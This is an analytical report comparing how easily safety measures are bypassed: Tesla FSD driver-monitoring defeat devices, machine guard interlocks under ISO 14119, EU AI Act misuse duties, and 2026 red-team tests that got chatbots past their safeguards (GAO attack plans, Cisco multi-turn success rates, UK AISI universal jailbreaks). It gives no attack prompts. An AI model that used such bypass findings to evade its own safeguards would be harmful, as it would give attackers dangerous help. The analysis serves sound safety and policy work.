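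One sentence in the regulation's general requirements covers tampering. It requires the carmaker to take "effective measures" against reasonably foreseeable misuse (a term also used in the EU's AI Act) and against unauthorised modification of the system's software and hardware. It does not specify how difficult a bypass must be, so the approving authority must judge which measures are effective. A plastic head would presumably count as misuse, because it changes nothing in the car.

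The warning times offer little protection against such a head, because they start when the driver looks away and the head always faces the road. A more useful provision requires the carmaker to have some way of assessing whether the driver is disengaged, for example through drowsiness, when the car has detected no driver input for a long time. The requirement to keep hands on the wheel also helps, because a cheat has to fool a second sensor, but FSD's exemption from it removes much of that obstacle. RDW said that FSD's sensors check whether the driver's hands are available to take over, but it did not explain how.

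The standard is moving towards hands-off driving. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reported that delegates in Geneva had endorsed amendments that would let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking by itself, during which drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to keep them on it elsewhere. The proposal also includes enhanced monitoring of disengaged drivers, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) told RDW that FSD appeared to go beyond even these amendments.

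### What regulators said about bypassing the monitoring

National regulators raised the possibility that drivers would get round the monitoring, but the public evidence that they did so is thin. Reuters obtained emails from regulators in the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway for *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026). The regulators' concerns included drivers' ability to circumvent the features meant to prevent phone use. Reuters mentioned this concern in only part of one sentence and did not attribute it to any official or country, so it is unclear whether anyone argued that circumvention was too easy or only that it was possible.

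Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, and the article contains no reply from RDW on this point. The closest thing to an answer is RDW's general statement that a driver using FSD is neither allowed nor able to read a newspaper, because the car requires proof of attention and eventually disables the system temporarily. That statement covers drivers whom the car has detected as inattentive, but not those who have fooled the camera.

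Regulators wrote in far more detail about other matters. Hans Nordin of the Swedish Transport Agency was "quite surprised" that Tesla let FSD exceed the speed limit, and asked whether the name "Full Self-Driving" might mislead buyers. Juhola questioned hands-free driving on icy roads with an 80 km/h limit. Some emails were favourable, including one from a Danish official who thought the cars had done very well in Copenhagen's rush hour.

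Traficom's assessment of June 23, published after the first reports of the plastic heads, raised no concern about circumvention either. The agency worried that drivers who use the system as intended might struggle to take over suddenly, because they must first get their hands back on a steering wheel that may be turning. Some Teslas also have an unusually shaped wheel that may be harder to grip. Traficom also examined overtaking on winding roads with poor visibility and the effects of wear on older cars, but its overall view of the system was positive.

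Circumvention was therefore a minor objection compared with speeding, winter driving and the name. These priorities are defensible, since every user of FSD has to be able to take over in an emergency and only some will buy a defeat device. But the approval depends on the monitoring more than the regulators' published comments suggest. Just Auto reported, for example, that an Estonian official said the country approved FSD despite worries about speeding because the driver remains responsible. Legal responsibility may deter some drivers from cheating, but it does not make the camera harder to fool.

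American evidence might have given more weight to concerns about driver monitoring. In September a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after people had filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. RDW maintains that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, because they use different software and have different functions. That is a fair reason to be cautious about applying the American cases directly, but without published European tests of the monitoring, there is little other evidence to use.

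### The changes and the vote

The clearest concession concerned speeding. Regulation 171 forbids systems from letting drivers set a standing margin above the speed limit, but the version of FSD that RDW approved allowed a margin of up to 50 percent, or 120 km/h on a road with an 80 km/h limit. Tesla argued that the car needs some flexibility when it misreads a limit, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. Traficom accepted that the margin allowed flexible driving but pointed out that it also allowed deliberate speeding. In June, Claims Journal (2026) quoted an unnamed person who understood that Sweden would vote in favour only if Tesla removed the function.

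On November 3, RDW announced that it had approved changes requested by Tesla, including a cut in the speed margin to 10 percent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The margin now returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, and RDW said the new name would appear on the car's display and in the manual.

The changes to driver monitoring were earlier warnings for inattentive drivers and a requirement to hold the wheel above 130 km/h. Both seem useful against ordinary distraction, but on most journeys they don't make a successful bypass any less useful. Earlier warnings make no difference when the monitoring already registers a plastic head as an attentive driver, and few EU roads allow speeds above 130 km/h.

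The larger countries gradually came to support approval. Germany's transport minister backed a fast approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*), although by December 2 Germany had not recognised the Dutch approval nationally. France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, had refused the system in July. In September France said it would run its own tests, and on December 4 Tabarot announced that it would vote yes (Claims Journal, 2026, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*). France asked Tesla to monitor the system's deployment there more closely and respond promptly to feedback from French drivers. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, so a vote could hardly succeed if both opposed it.

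It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the changes and how much to lobbying. Tesla had encouraged its customers to press regulators for approval, and officials complained of being flooded with emails. Tesla's policy manager apologised to a Norwegian official and wrote that such emails usually do not help. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation in Claims Journal, nevertheless concluded that Tesla's pressure on governments was working.

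The outcome was still open on December 5. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the Commission had postponed the committee's meeting to December 15. According to a letter from the Commission, everyone involved considered further technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval. Even after approval, Tesla would choose when to activate the system in France and on which cars, Loupia's *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE* (2026) reported.

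Through the European procedure, regulators got Tesla to change the system's name and tighten its limits within seven months of the Dutch approval. They did not have to wait for a series of crashes, as NHTSA did. But only part of the decision came before sale, since tens of thousands of Dutch drivers were already using the system with the 50 percent margin and the original monitoring while other countries were still reviewing the file.

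### Devices that unlock the feature

Some owners have used FSD without waiting for approval. Tesla builds the necessary hardware into cars worldwide and uses a software lock to keep FSD off in countries that have not approved it. When a regulator refuses approval, the feature stays in the car and only the lock prevents its use. In April 2026 Electrek described small plug-in modules, costing about €500, that bypass the lock. Even a fully attentive driver who uses one is running a system that no authority has approved for those roads.

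The modules cost more than ten times as much as a plastic head, yet they seem to have sold well. The usual figure is 100,000. Teslarati wrote that over 100,000 owners in China alone had reportedly installed one, while Electrek gave a similar number for the vehicles in Tesla's crackdown across all the countries where FSD lacked approval. Neither said who made the count. If the figure is right, buyers spent around €50 million on the modules. They needed money but little skill, because people in Poland, Ukraine and elsewhere had already developed the bypass and were distributing it.

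Tesla responded quickly. Owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey reported that the company had woken their cars remotely, detected the modules and removed FSD, leaving only basic Autopilot. According to Carscoops, Tesla told owners in a message displayed in their cars that it had disabled some functions for safety reasons because of an "unauthorized third-party device". South Korea's transport ministry reportedly considers the modifications illegal, punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine of roughly $13,000.

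This was a much firmer response than the plastic heads have received, probably for two reasons. An electronic module can leave traces that the carmaker can detect remotely, while a plastic head is designed to look like a normal driver to the camera. Tesla also has a commercial interest in controlling access to FSD, which it sells by monthly subscription, and widespread unapproved use could damage its pending EU application.

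These modules also complicate the argument for refusing approval. If a country refuses, some owners will use the feature anyway, without local tests or the monthly reports that RDW receives. Approval would remove most of the demand for the modules, but it would also give many more drivers access to FSD, including some who would then buy a plastic head. In Finland, for example, around 6,500 cars have suitable hardware, and probably only a fraction of their owners would pay €500 to use FSD illegally.

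The penalty may not have lasted. *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026), by the accessory seller Basenor, relays a late-August post on X saying that Tesla was restoring FSD to some of the owners it had banned. This is weak evidence, and the post did not establish why Tesla did so. If the post is correct, those owners lost the feature for a few months at most, which would do little to discourage others from buying such a hack.

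## European product law and foreseeable defeat

UN Regulation 171 requires carmakers to take effective measures against foreseeable misuse but does not specify how hard a bypass has to be. Factory safety has a more definite test. Many machines have an interlocked guard, such as a door with a switch that stops the machine when the door is opened. A worker who fools the switch can run the machine with the door open. The international standard for such interlocks is ISO 14119, *Safety of machinery* (third edition, 2024). BSI, the British standards body, summarises the standard in its listing, *Safety of machinery*, and gives one aim as minimising the possibility of defeat "in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

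Under the standard, defeat of an interlock is reasonably foreseeable if someone can do it by hand or with readily available objects. The 2013 edition's examples include coins, wire and adhesive tape. The test sets a minimum level of difficulty, based on what a worker is likely to have within reach, and does not require an interlock that nobody can defeat.

### Removing the reason to bypass a guard

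ISO 14119 treats the worker's motive as a design problem. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from a company that sells interlocks, describes a process of four steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Follow the basic rules for choosing and installing an interlock. Some simple switches are acceptable only if the designer can foresee that nobody will defeat them.
2. Work out whether workers would have a reason to defeat it.
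3. Remove or reduce that reason by changing the machine, where possible.
4. If a reason remains, make defeat harder, for example by mounting the switch out of reach or using coded parts that an everyday object cannot imitate.

Suppose a machine jams and the worker has to see it moving to find out why, but it stops whenever the guard opens. The worker then has to defeat the guard to do the job, unless the machine has a slow mode that is safe with the guard open. ISO (2007) noted in an amendment to the first edition that alternative modes of operation can avoid the temptation to defeat a guard. It also said that the extent of the protective measures should depend on how likely an attempt is and how dangerous a successful one would be. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists an assessment matrix for rating the incentive to bypass a protective device.

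### How often workers bypass guards

The best recent figures are in DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey that its research institute conducted between 2020 and 2022. The institute recruited 839 people, most of them workplace-safety professionals, through trade fairs, seminars, trade journals and social media. On average, they estimated that workers defeated safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines in the companies they supervised, 17.2 percent only for certain tasks and 10 percent permanently. The estimates varied widely and came from people who chose to answer a five-minute questionnaire.

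The earlier *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) combined a questionnaire for about 1,000 safety experts with a detailed analysis of about 200 machines. According to DGUV, the experts' estimates implied that at least 37 percent of stationary industrial machines were affected. The newer survey's lower figure of 27 percent may not reflect any improvement, because the 2006 project came out of the metalworking industry, and the newer estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6 percent. However, 57 percent of the later respondents thought that bypassing had become rarer over the previous decade.

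The survey supports the standard's emphasis on motive. Asked which tasks most often lead workers to defeat safeguards, 63 percent of respondents named troubleshooting, and just over half named setting up and repairing machines. About 45 percent said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 15 percent for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) likewise attributed much of the problem to machines that offered no safe way to do these jobs, and noted that newer machines were affected too.

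Half of the respondents reported a case in which a superior knew of the bypass. Where managers tolerated bypassing, an estimated 33 percent of machines were affected, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. One respondent in five had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard, typically during installation or testing. About a quarter knew of a resulting accident in a company they worked with, and EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) estimates roughly 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

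A manufacturer that knows these figures can hardly argue that it could not have foreseen a worker bypassing a guard.

### What machinery law carries over

Standards are voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows one that the EU has recognised for the purpose, its machine is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces a 2006 directive from January 2027, keeps the directive's rule that guards and protective devices must not be easy to bypass and its duty to design for reasonably foreseeable misuse. It adds a requirement that control systems withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard.

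In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the law for machines that contain AI. It amended the AI Act to move machinery to a list of products, already including vehicles and aircraft, to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. A commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. That seems a fair description of the plan, but the Commission still has to write the requirements, and how strict they are on bypasses will depend on the wording.

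### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act sets its most detailed safety duties for high-risk systems. These include AI used in certain sensitive fields, such as recruitment, and AI safety components in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

What counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse under the Act depends on a system's intended purpose. The European Commission's text defines that purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. ("Provider" is the Act's word for the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.)

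The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to estimate and evaluate the risks of such misuse. The provider must reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and add other controls for those it cannot eliminate. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", though the article does not specify how much risk that is. The provider must also test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, but the article leaves the provider to choose thresholds that suit the system's purpose.

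The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a bypass is so elaborate that no reasonable design would stop it, the provider need not address it under this duty.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act covers robustness. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people. They must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit vulnerabilities and alter the systems' use or performance. Here too the Act gives no figure, and it leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulties of applying these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research.

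The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table gives the current dates, from the Omnibus and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Commission's powers to restrict or recall those models | August 2, 2026 |
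| High-risk systems in listed fields, such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Matching requirements for AI in machinery | by August 2, 2028 |

A company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The exemption could discourage a company from replacing a weak safeguard if the replacement counted as a significant change and brought the whole system under the high-risk duties.

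### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks, so its intended purpose is a poor guide to how it might be misused. The Act treats the most capable of these models as posing systemic risk, which is the risk that their advanced abilities will cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming). Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and other cyberattacks.

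The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way of meeting these duties. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. They must also test how far someone could circumvent or disable the safeguards, and take account of how they release the model.

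Under the Code, each developer defines its own risk levels and criteria for accepting them, with some allowance for error, and commits not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. The Code sets no fixed threshold for safeguards, such as the number of hours they must withstand expert attack or the share of attempts they must block. Two developers could therefore get the same red-teaming result, perhaps a universal jailbreak after 40 hours, and reach opposite decisions without either clearly breaching the Code.

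Following the Code also gives a developer less legal protection than following a recognised machine-safety standard. The European Union stated in the 2026 amendments that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Developers can still show that they meet their obligations by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

### Powers to restrict, withdraw or recall

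Under the Act, withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall gets it back from those who already have it, takes it out of service or disables it. A company can do both at once by switching off a chatbot on its own servers, but this is much harder with 10,000 machines in other people's factories.

For AI systems, the power lies mainly with national market surveillance authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does too little, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system. If a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, *Article 82* lets the authority require measures to remove that risk. The company therefore could not rely on its earlier test results alone if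 someone posted an easy bypass after the system was sold.

The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system. There are exceptions, such as AI in regulated products. Chatbots from the company that trained the underlying model are usually covered. The 2026 amendments give the office the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, including inspections. The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on companies that do not comply.

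A separate procedure covers the models themselves. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Article 92* lets it use outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then request that the developer add safeguards, if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, where this is necessary and appropriate. If the developer does not comply with a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither article specifies how easy a jailbreak must be before the Commission should act.

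### A robot whose camera can be taped over

Instead of fencing off a robot arm that moves heavy parts, a factory might use a camera and an AI system that stops the arm when it detects a person too close. If a worker covers the lens with tape, the system detects nobody and the arm keeps moving at full speed.

ISO 14119 formally covers interlocks on guards, and this robot has no guard, so the standard's test applies only by analogy. Under that test, covering the lens with tape is a reasonably foreseeable defeat, because tape is readily available and applying it takes seconds. The Machinery Regulation's rule against protective devices that are easy to bypass applies to the camera directly and supports the same conclusion.

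The designer would next ask why workers would bypass the safeguard. Suppose the robot jams 12 times a shift, and each time a worker steps in to clear the jam, the robot stops and takes four minutes to restart. Taping over the camera then saves 48 minutes a shift. If the designer adds a slow mode that lets the worker approach safely and cuts the delay to 30 seconds, taping saves only six minutes. Some workers would still use tape, so the designer would also make the bypass harder, for example by moving the camera out of reach or adding a second sensor. The best measure is probably to make the robot treat a blocked view as a fault and stop. Workers would then gain nothing by using tape, but the designer would have to repeat the analysis for the next-easiest bypass.

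Under the AI Act, the software that recognises people is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. It is high-risk if machinery law also requires an outside body to assess the product. Before July 2026, the Act's own duties were set to apply to it eventually. Now the manufacturer will instead have to follow any requirements the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation, and those requirements must reflect the Act's duties.

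If the new requirements follow Article 9 closely, the manufacturer would have to treat the tape as foreseeable misuse, especially given the German surveys. It would need to estimate how often workers would tape over the lens and how badly the robot could hurt them, and then reduce the risk as far as feasible. It would also set a threshold before testing, perhaps that the robot must stop within half a second in 999 of 1,000 trials with a covered lens. An assessor could check whether the robot met that threshold, but nothing in the Act would show whether 999 was enough.

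Article 15's provision on "unauthorised third parties" may not cover a worker who tapes over a camera at the employer's own factory, particularly if a manager has approved it. The article's duty to withstand faults arising from contact with people fits the case better.

The original robot would fail both tests, but the tests could give different results for a bypass that needs special equipment. Suppose that defeating the camera took an engineer 200 hours and a custom-built device. Nobody could do that by hand or with readily available objects, so the robot would pass the machine-safety test. If somebody then sold the device for $30, it could become a readily available object, and the same robot might fail. The AI Act covers such changes more explicitly, because Article 9 makes risk management continuous and requires providers to use what they learn after sale.

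### Whether "foreseeable" needs a fixed threshold

Companies complain that they cannot tell in advance what they must foresee. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) argues that the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse "creates as many questions as it answers". It objects that the definition relies on an intended purpose without explaining whose intention counts or whether anyone has to state it in advance. This criticism seems too harsh, because the Act separately defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends and specifies in its documents. The more serious uncertainty is how much effort a misuse must take before it is no longer foreseeable. The Act gives no general rule for this. The closest it comes is in the explanation of its new ban on systems that make intimate images of real people, which refers to foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical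 modification".

The usual reply is that a flexible test suits risks of very different sizes. Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* explains the provider's duties through proportionality and the state of the art, and proposes criteria for calibrating them. On this view, a company should prepare for less likely bypasses when the possible harm is greater, and use the protections that competent developers already have. ISO's 2007 amendment applied similar reasoning to interlocks. A single threshold, such as ten hours of work to bypass the safeguards, would be too strict for a system that can do little harm and far too lax for one that could help someone build a biological weapon.

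This is a good argument against one number for every product, but it does not justify having no numbers. The word "foreseeable" works tolerably well in machine safety because a standard lists everyday objects and surveys show what workers do. For AI, the Commission could set different thresholds for different kinds of harm and revise them as attacks become easier. Until it or the standards bodies do so, companies that want to sell a system will largely decide for themselves how hard its safeguards must be to bypass.

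## How much effort it takes to get past a chatbot's safeguards

Setting a threshold for chatbots, as ISO 14119 does for machine guards, first requires knowing how hard their safeguards are to bypass now. Four tests from 2026 give the best public figures. Auditors working for the US Congress needed less than 12 hours and British government experts needed six, while Anthropic's red-teamers failed after more than 1,700 hours. The fourth test measured success rates instead of time, and these ranged from 2 to 88 percent. Much of the variation arises because the testers were trying to do different things.

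### The covert tests of four chatbots

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes covert tests the agency ran in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. GAO identified the four most used AI platforms from usage statistics: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each. The report labels the platforms A to D, so readers cannot tell which results came from which product.

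All four platforms' safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account. GAO's investigators got past them every time with what the agency calls common techniques, and each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO withheld its methods and redacted the plans.

Twelve hours is an upper limit, and GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The word "common" is probably a better indication of the difficulty. The investigators did not have to invent an attack, so their time is closer to how long it takes to reuse a known bypass than to how long it takes to discover one.

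The agency worked out with experts which parts of the plans it could safely verify, then checked their feasibility through research, surveillance and interviews. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one of the people the agency consulted commanded a big-city fire department's bomb squad. The checks also found mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions a plan that put roads in the wrong place and another site where high walls would have got in the way. An attacker who visited the site would presumably notice such errors too, so they make the plans less useful but not useless. "Feasible" here is a judgement by investigators and experts, who could not try the plans out.

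GAO also acknowledged that the information wasn't new. In its view, the platforms' contribution was combining it into a workable plan within hours, instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise take.

### What the companies replied

None of the four companies denied that people can get dangerous material out of their products. According to Mascaro, Anthropic wrote that it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. Google pointed out that the agency had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. All four told the agency that they had strengthened their models or safeguards since the spring.

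The most important objection was that the test had no control group, as Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports. A second team could have attempted the same plans with only a search engine. If that team had also finished in 12 hours, the chatbots would have added almost no risk. Without that comparison, the figure of "weeks or months" seems to be an informed estimate, and the claim that AI speeds up the planning depends on it.

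Each company had built its product to refuse such requests, and the products did refuse, but the refusals didn't last. The lack of a control group is a fair objection to conclusions about harm, since a control group would have shown how much this failure mattered, but it doesn't change the finding that the safeguards failed.

SpaceXAI made the narrower point that the agency had used a paid US account, which the company said carries a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. A free account, or one in another country, might have been harder to exploit. But an attacker who learned that paying customers face looser rules could easily buy a subscription. The payment might help the police find the attacker later, but this kind of test can't measure that deterrent.

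The small sample is a further weakness. The investigators tested each platform once, and The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the press coverage, notes that the agency said its sample was not statistically significant. If the safeguards on each of four platforms held half the time against testers like these, all four would still fail a single round of tests about one time in 16. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that these safeguards fail often, but it is poor evidence of whether any one of them fails 60 percent or 99 percent of the time, and it cannot be used to rank the companies.

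The report has no recommendations section. It concludes that the technology in its current state can be dangerous and that its misuse is a growing risk to national and economic security. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, plans a hearing early in 2027. Raw Story reports that she wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards. Someone would then have to decide what counts as adequate, which the agency did not attempt.

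### Success rates for 15 models

A much larger test can show differences between models. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026), who worked for the networking and security company Cisco, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. People can use closed models only through the company's own service or its partners. The researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards. In one part of the test, the attacker sent a single message. In the other, the attacker could continue over several turns and adapt to the model's answers. They sent roughly 30,000 single messages and ran nearly 7,000 attacks over several turns, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

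Cisco reported that the success rate of attacks using one message ranged from 2.19 percent against the most resistant model to 64.91 percent against the least resistant. Over several turns, the rate ranged from 7.89 to 88.30 percent. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the rate against the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 34.2 percent with one message to 88.3 percent over several turns. The rate rose from 18.1 to 73.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.7 to 24.7 percent for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Claude models had the smallest gaps between the two rates.

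Conley and Chang criticize the usual safety benchmarks for reporting only how often a single message gets past a model's safeguards. A buyer who read only that figure would think GPT-5.4's safeguards almost never fail, although a persistent attacker got past them about one time in four.

However, three small Amazon models, Nova Lite, Nova Lite 2 and Nova Micro, failed more than three times as often with one message as over several turns, according to a press report reposted on longform.social. Given the ranges for the whole group, their failure rates must have been above 23 percent with one message and below 22 percent over several turns. They therefore did worse than both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro with one message, but better than both over several turns.

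That result is odd, because an attacker who is allowed several turns can always stop after the first. The most likely explanation is that the two parts of the test used different attacks, and the Nova models happened to be weak against those in the first part. If so, the jump from one message to several for the other models may also be due partly to the choice of attacks and not only to persistence. The practical advice still applies either way, because a model that does well on one set of attacks can do badly on another.

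### Expert searches for a universal jailbreak

Finding a universal jailbreak is harder than getting a single forbidden answer. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reports. It also worked in tasks where the model acts as an agent and carries out many steps itself. The testers were expert red-teamers, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

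OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute could not verify how well the final version worked because the deployed version had a configuration issue. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier set of safeguards, and only to requests about hacking.

Fixing individual jailbreaks stops other people from copying them, but the next model's results suggest that it does much less to stop experts from finding new ones. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, reports, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks reported to it.

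Anthropic got a very different result in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers spent a total of more than 1,700 hours attacking the classifiers. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which the paper defines as a method that consistently draws highly detailed answers to all of the target questions.

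Some testers may still have had lesser successes. Anthropic compared versions of its system by how often testers found vulnerabilities and by the shortest time anyone took to find one, and both measures allow for such successes. The company was also testing its own product, whereas the British institute and the congressional auditors were testing other people's.

Even when testers find no universal jailbreaks, the effort needed to find one remains uncertain. If testers found them at a steady rate of one per 570 hours of work, they would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Finding none in that time is therefore consistent with an average effort of several hundred hours or of many thousands.

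### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table sets the four tests side by side.

| Tester | Target | Attackers | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | Investigators using common techniques | One feasible attack plan from each | Four out of four, each in under 12 hours |
| Conley and Chang | 15 closed models | Cisco researchers with large sets of attacks | One successful attack | 2–65% with one message, 8–88% over several turns |
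| AI Security Institute | GPT-5.5 | Expert red-teamers | One method that works on all the malicious cyber requests supplied | Found in six hours |
| Anthropic | Claude's weapons classifiers | Red-teamers, 1,700 hours between them | One method that draws detailed answers to all the target questions | None found |

The two tests do not show that Anthropic's safeguards are at least 280 times as hard to bypass as OpenAI's, although 1,700 divided by six gives that ratio. One test concerned hacking and the other weapons of mass destruction, and developers protect some subjects far more heavily than others. Davies, who works at the British institute, reported that bypassing the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, a thirtyfold difference due to the subject of the request. Cybersecurity is also difficult to protect, because people who defend computers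 ask many of the same questions as people who attack them, and a strict filter would block both.

The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's is the total time spent by all its testers. If 100 people had shared the work equally, each would have spent 17 hours, and some would have repeated one another's failures. The six-hour figure is the time it took to develop one successful attack. A fair comparison would give both systems to the same team for the same period.

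Success rates do not convert neatly into hours either. In Cisco's test, 7.89 percent of multi-turn attacks succeeded against the most resistant model. If each attack had the same independent chance of working, an attacker would need about 13 on average, or roughly two hours at ten minutes per attack. That would produce a single success, possibly on an easy subject, while the institute's six hours produced a method that worked on every request in the set. The method would be much more useful to a person who needs help with a long project.

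Testers also differ in what they know about their target. When the institute worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 in 2025, the company gave it non-public prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its internal safety monitoring models, CyberScoop reported. Outsiders don't have this access, so if the GPT-5.5 testers had similar help, an equally skilled criminal would probably have needed more than six hours. Such access helps testers find weaknesses before criminals do, but it makes their times a poor estimate of how long ordinary users would need.

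The consequences of getting caught also vary. The congressional investigators worked undercover, so a platform could treat them like any other customer. One platform locked their account, but only after giving them the information, and another deleted parts of a conversation, possibly by mistake, according to Raw Story. An expert who tests a system with the developer's agreement presumably doesn't have to worry about being locked out and can keep trying after hundreds of refusals. A success rate like Cisco's doesn't reflect this risk, because it counts the hundredth attack the same as the first, even though a real account might not have lasted that long.

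Suspensions could greatly hinder attackers who need many attempts. Suppose an attack works 8 percent of the time and the company closes an account after five failed attempts. About a third of attackers would succeed before losing their first account, and the rest would have to open another or give up. Nobody has published a proper test of this for a major chatbot, although such a test would measure the whole system more realistically than any of the four figures in the table.

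### Whether bypasses are getting harder

The strongest evidence that safeguards have improved comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. This appears to be the comparison Davies described, in which the team reused a known attack on the older model, so the figure probably overstates the improvement. According to the report, the finding also applies only to the models with the strongest safeguards and to certain kinds of malicious request.

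Anthropic's successive safeguards against weapons misuse show a similar trend. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming but refused far too many harmless requests. A later version was practical to use, although it required 23.7 percent more computation, and people whom Anthropic offered a reward for breaking it found one universal jailbreak. They found none in the January 2026 version, which added less than a fortieth of the computation required by one of the alternatives in the paper. The reduction in computation may matter as much as the added protection, since a developer is more likely to keep a safeguard switched on if it is cheap to run and rarely annoys customers.

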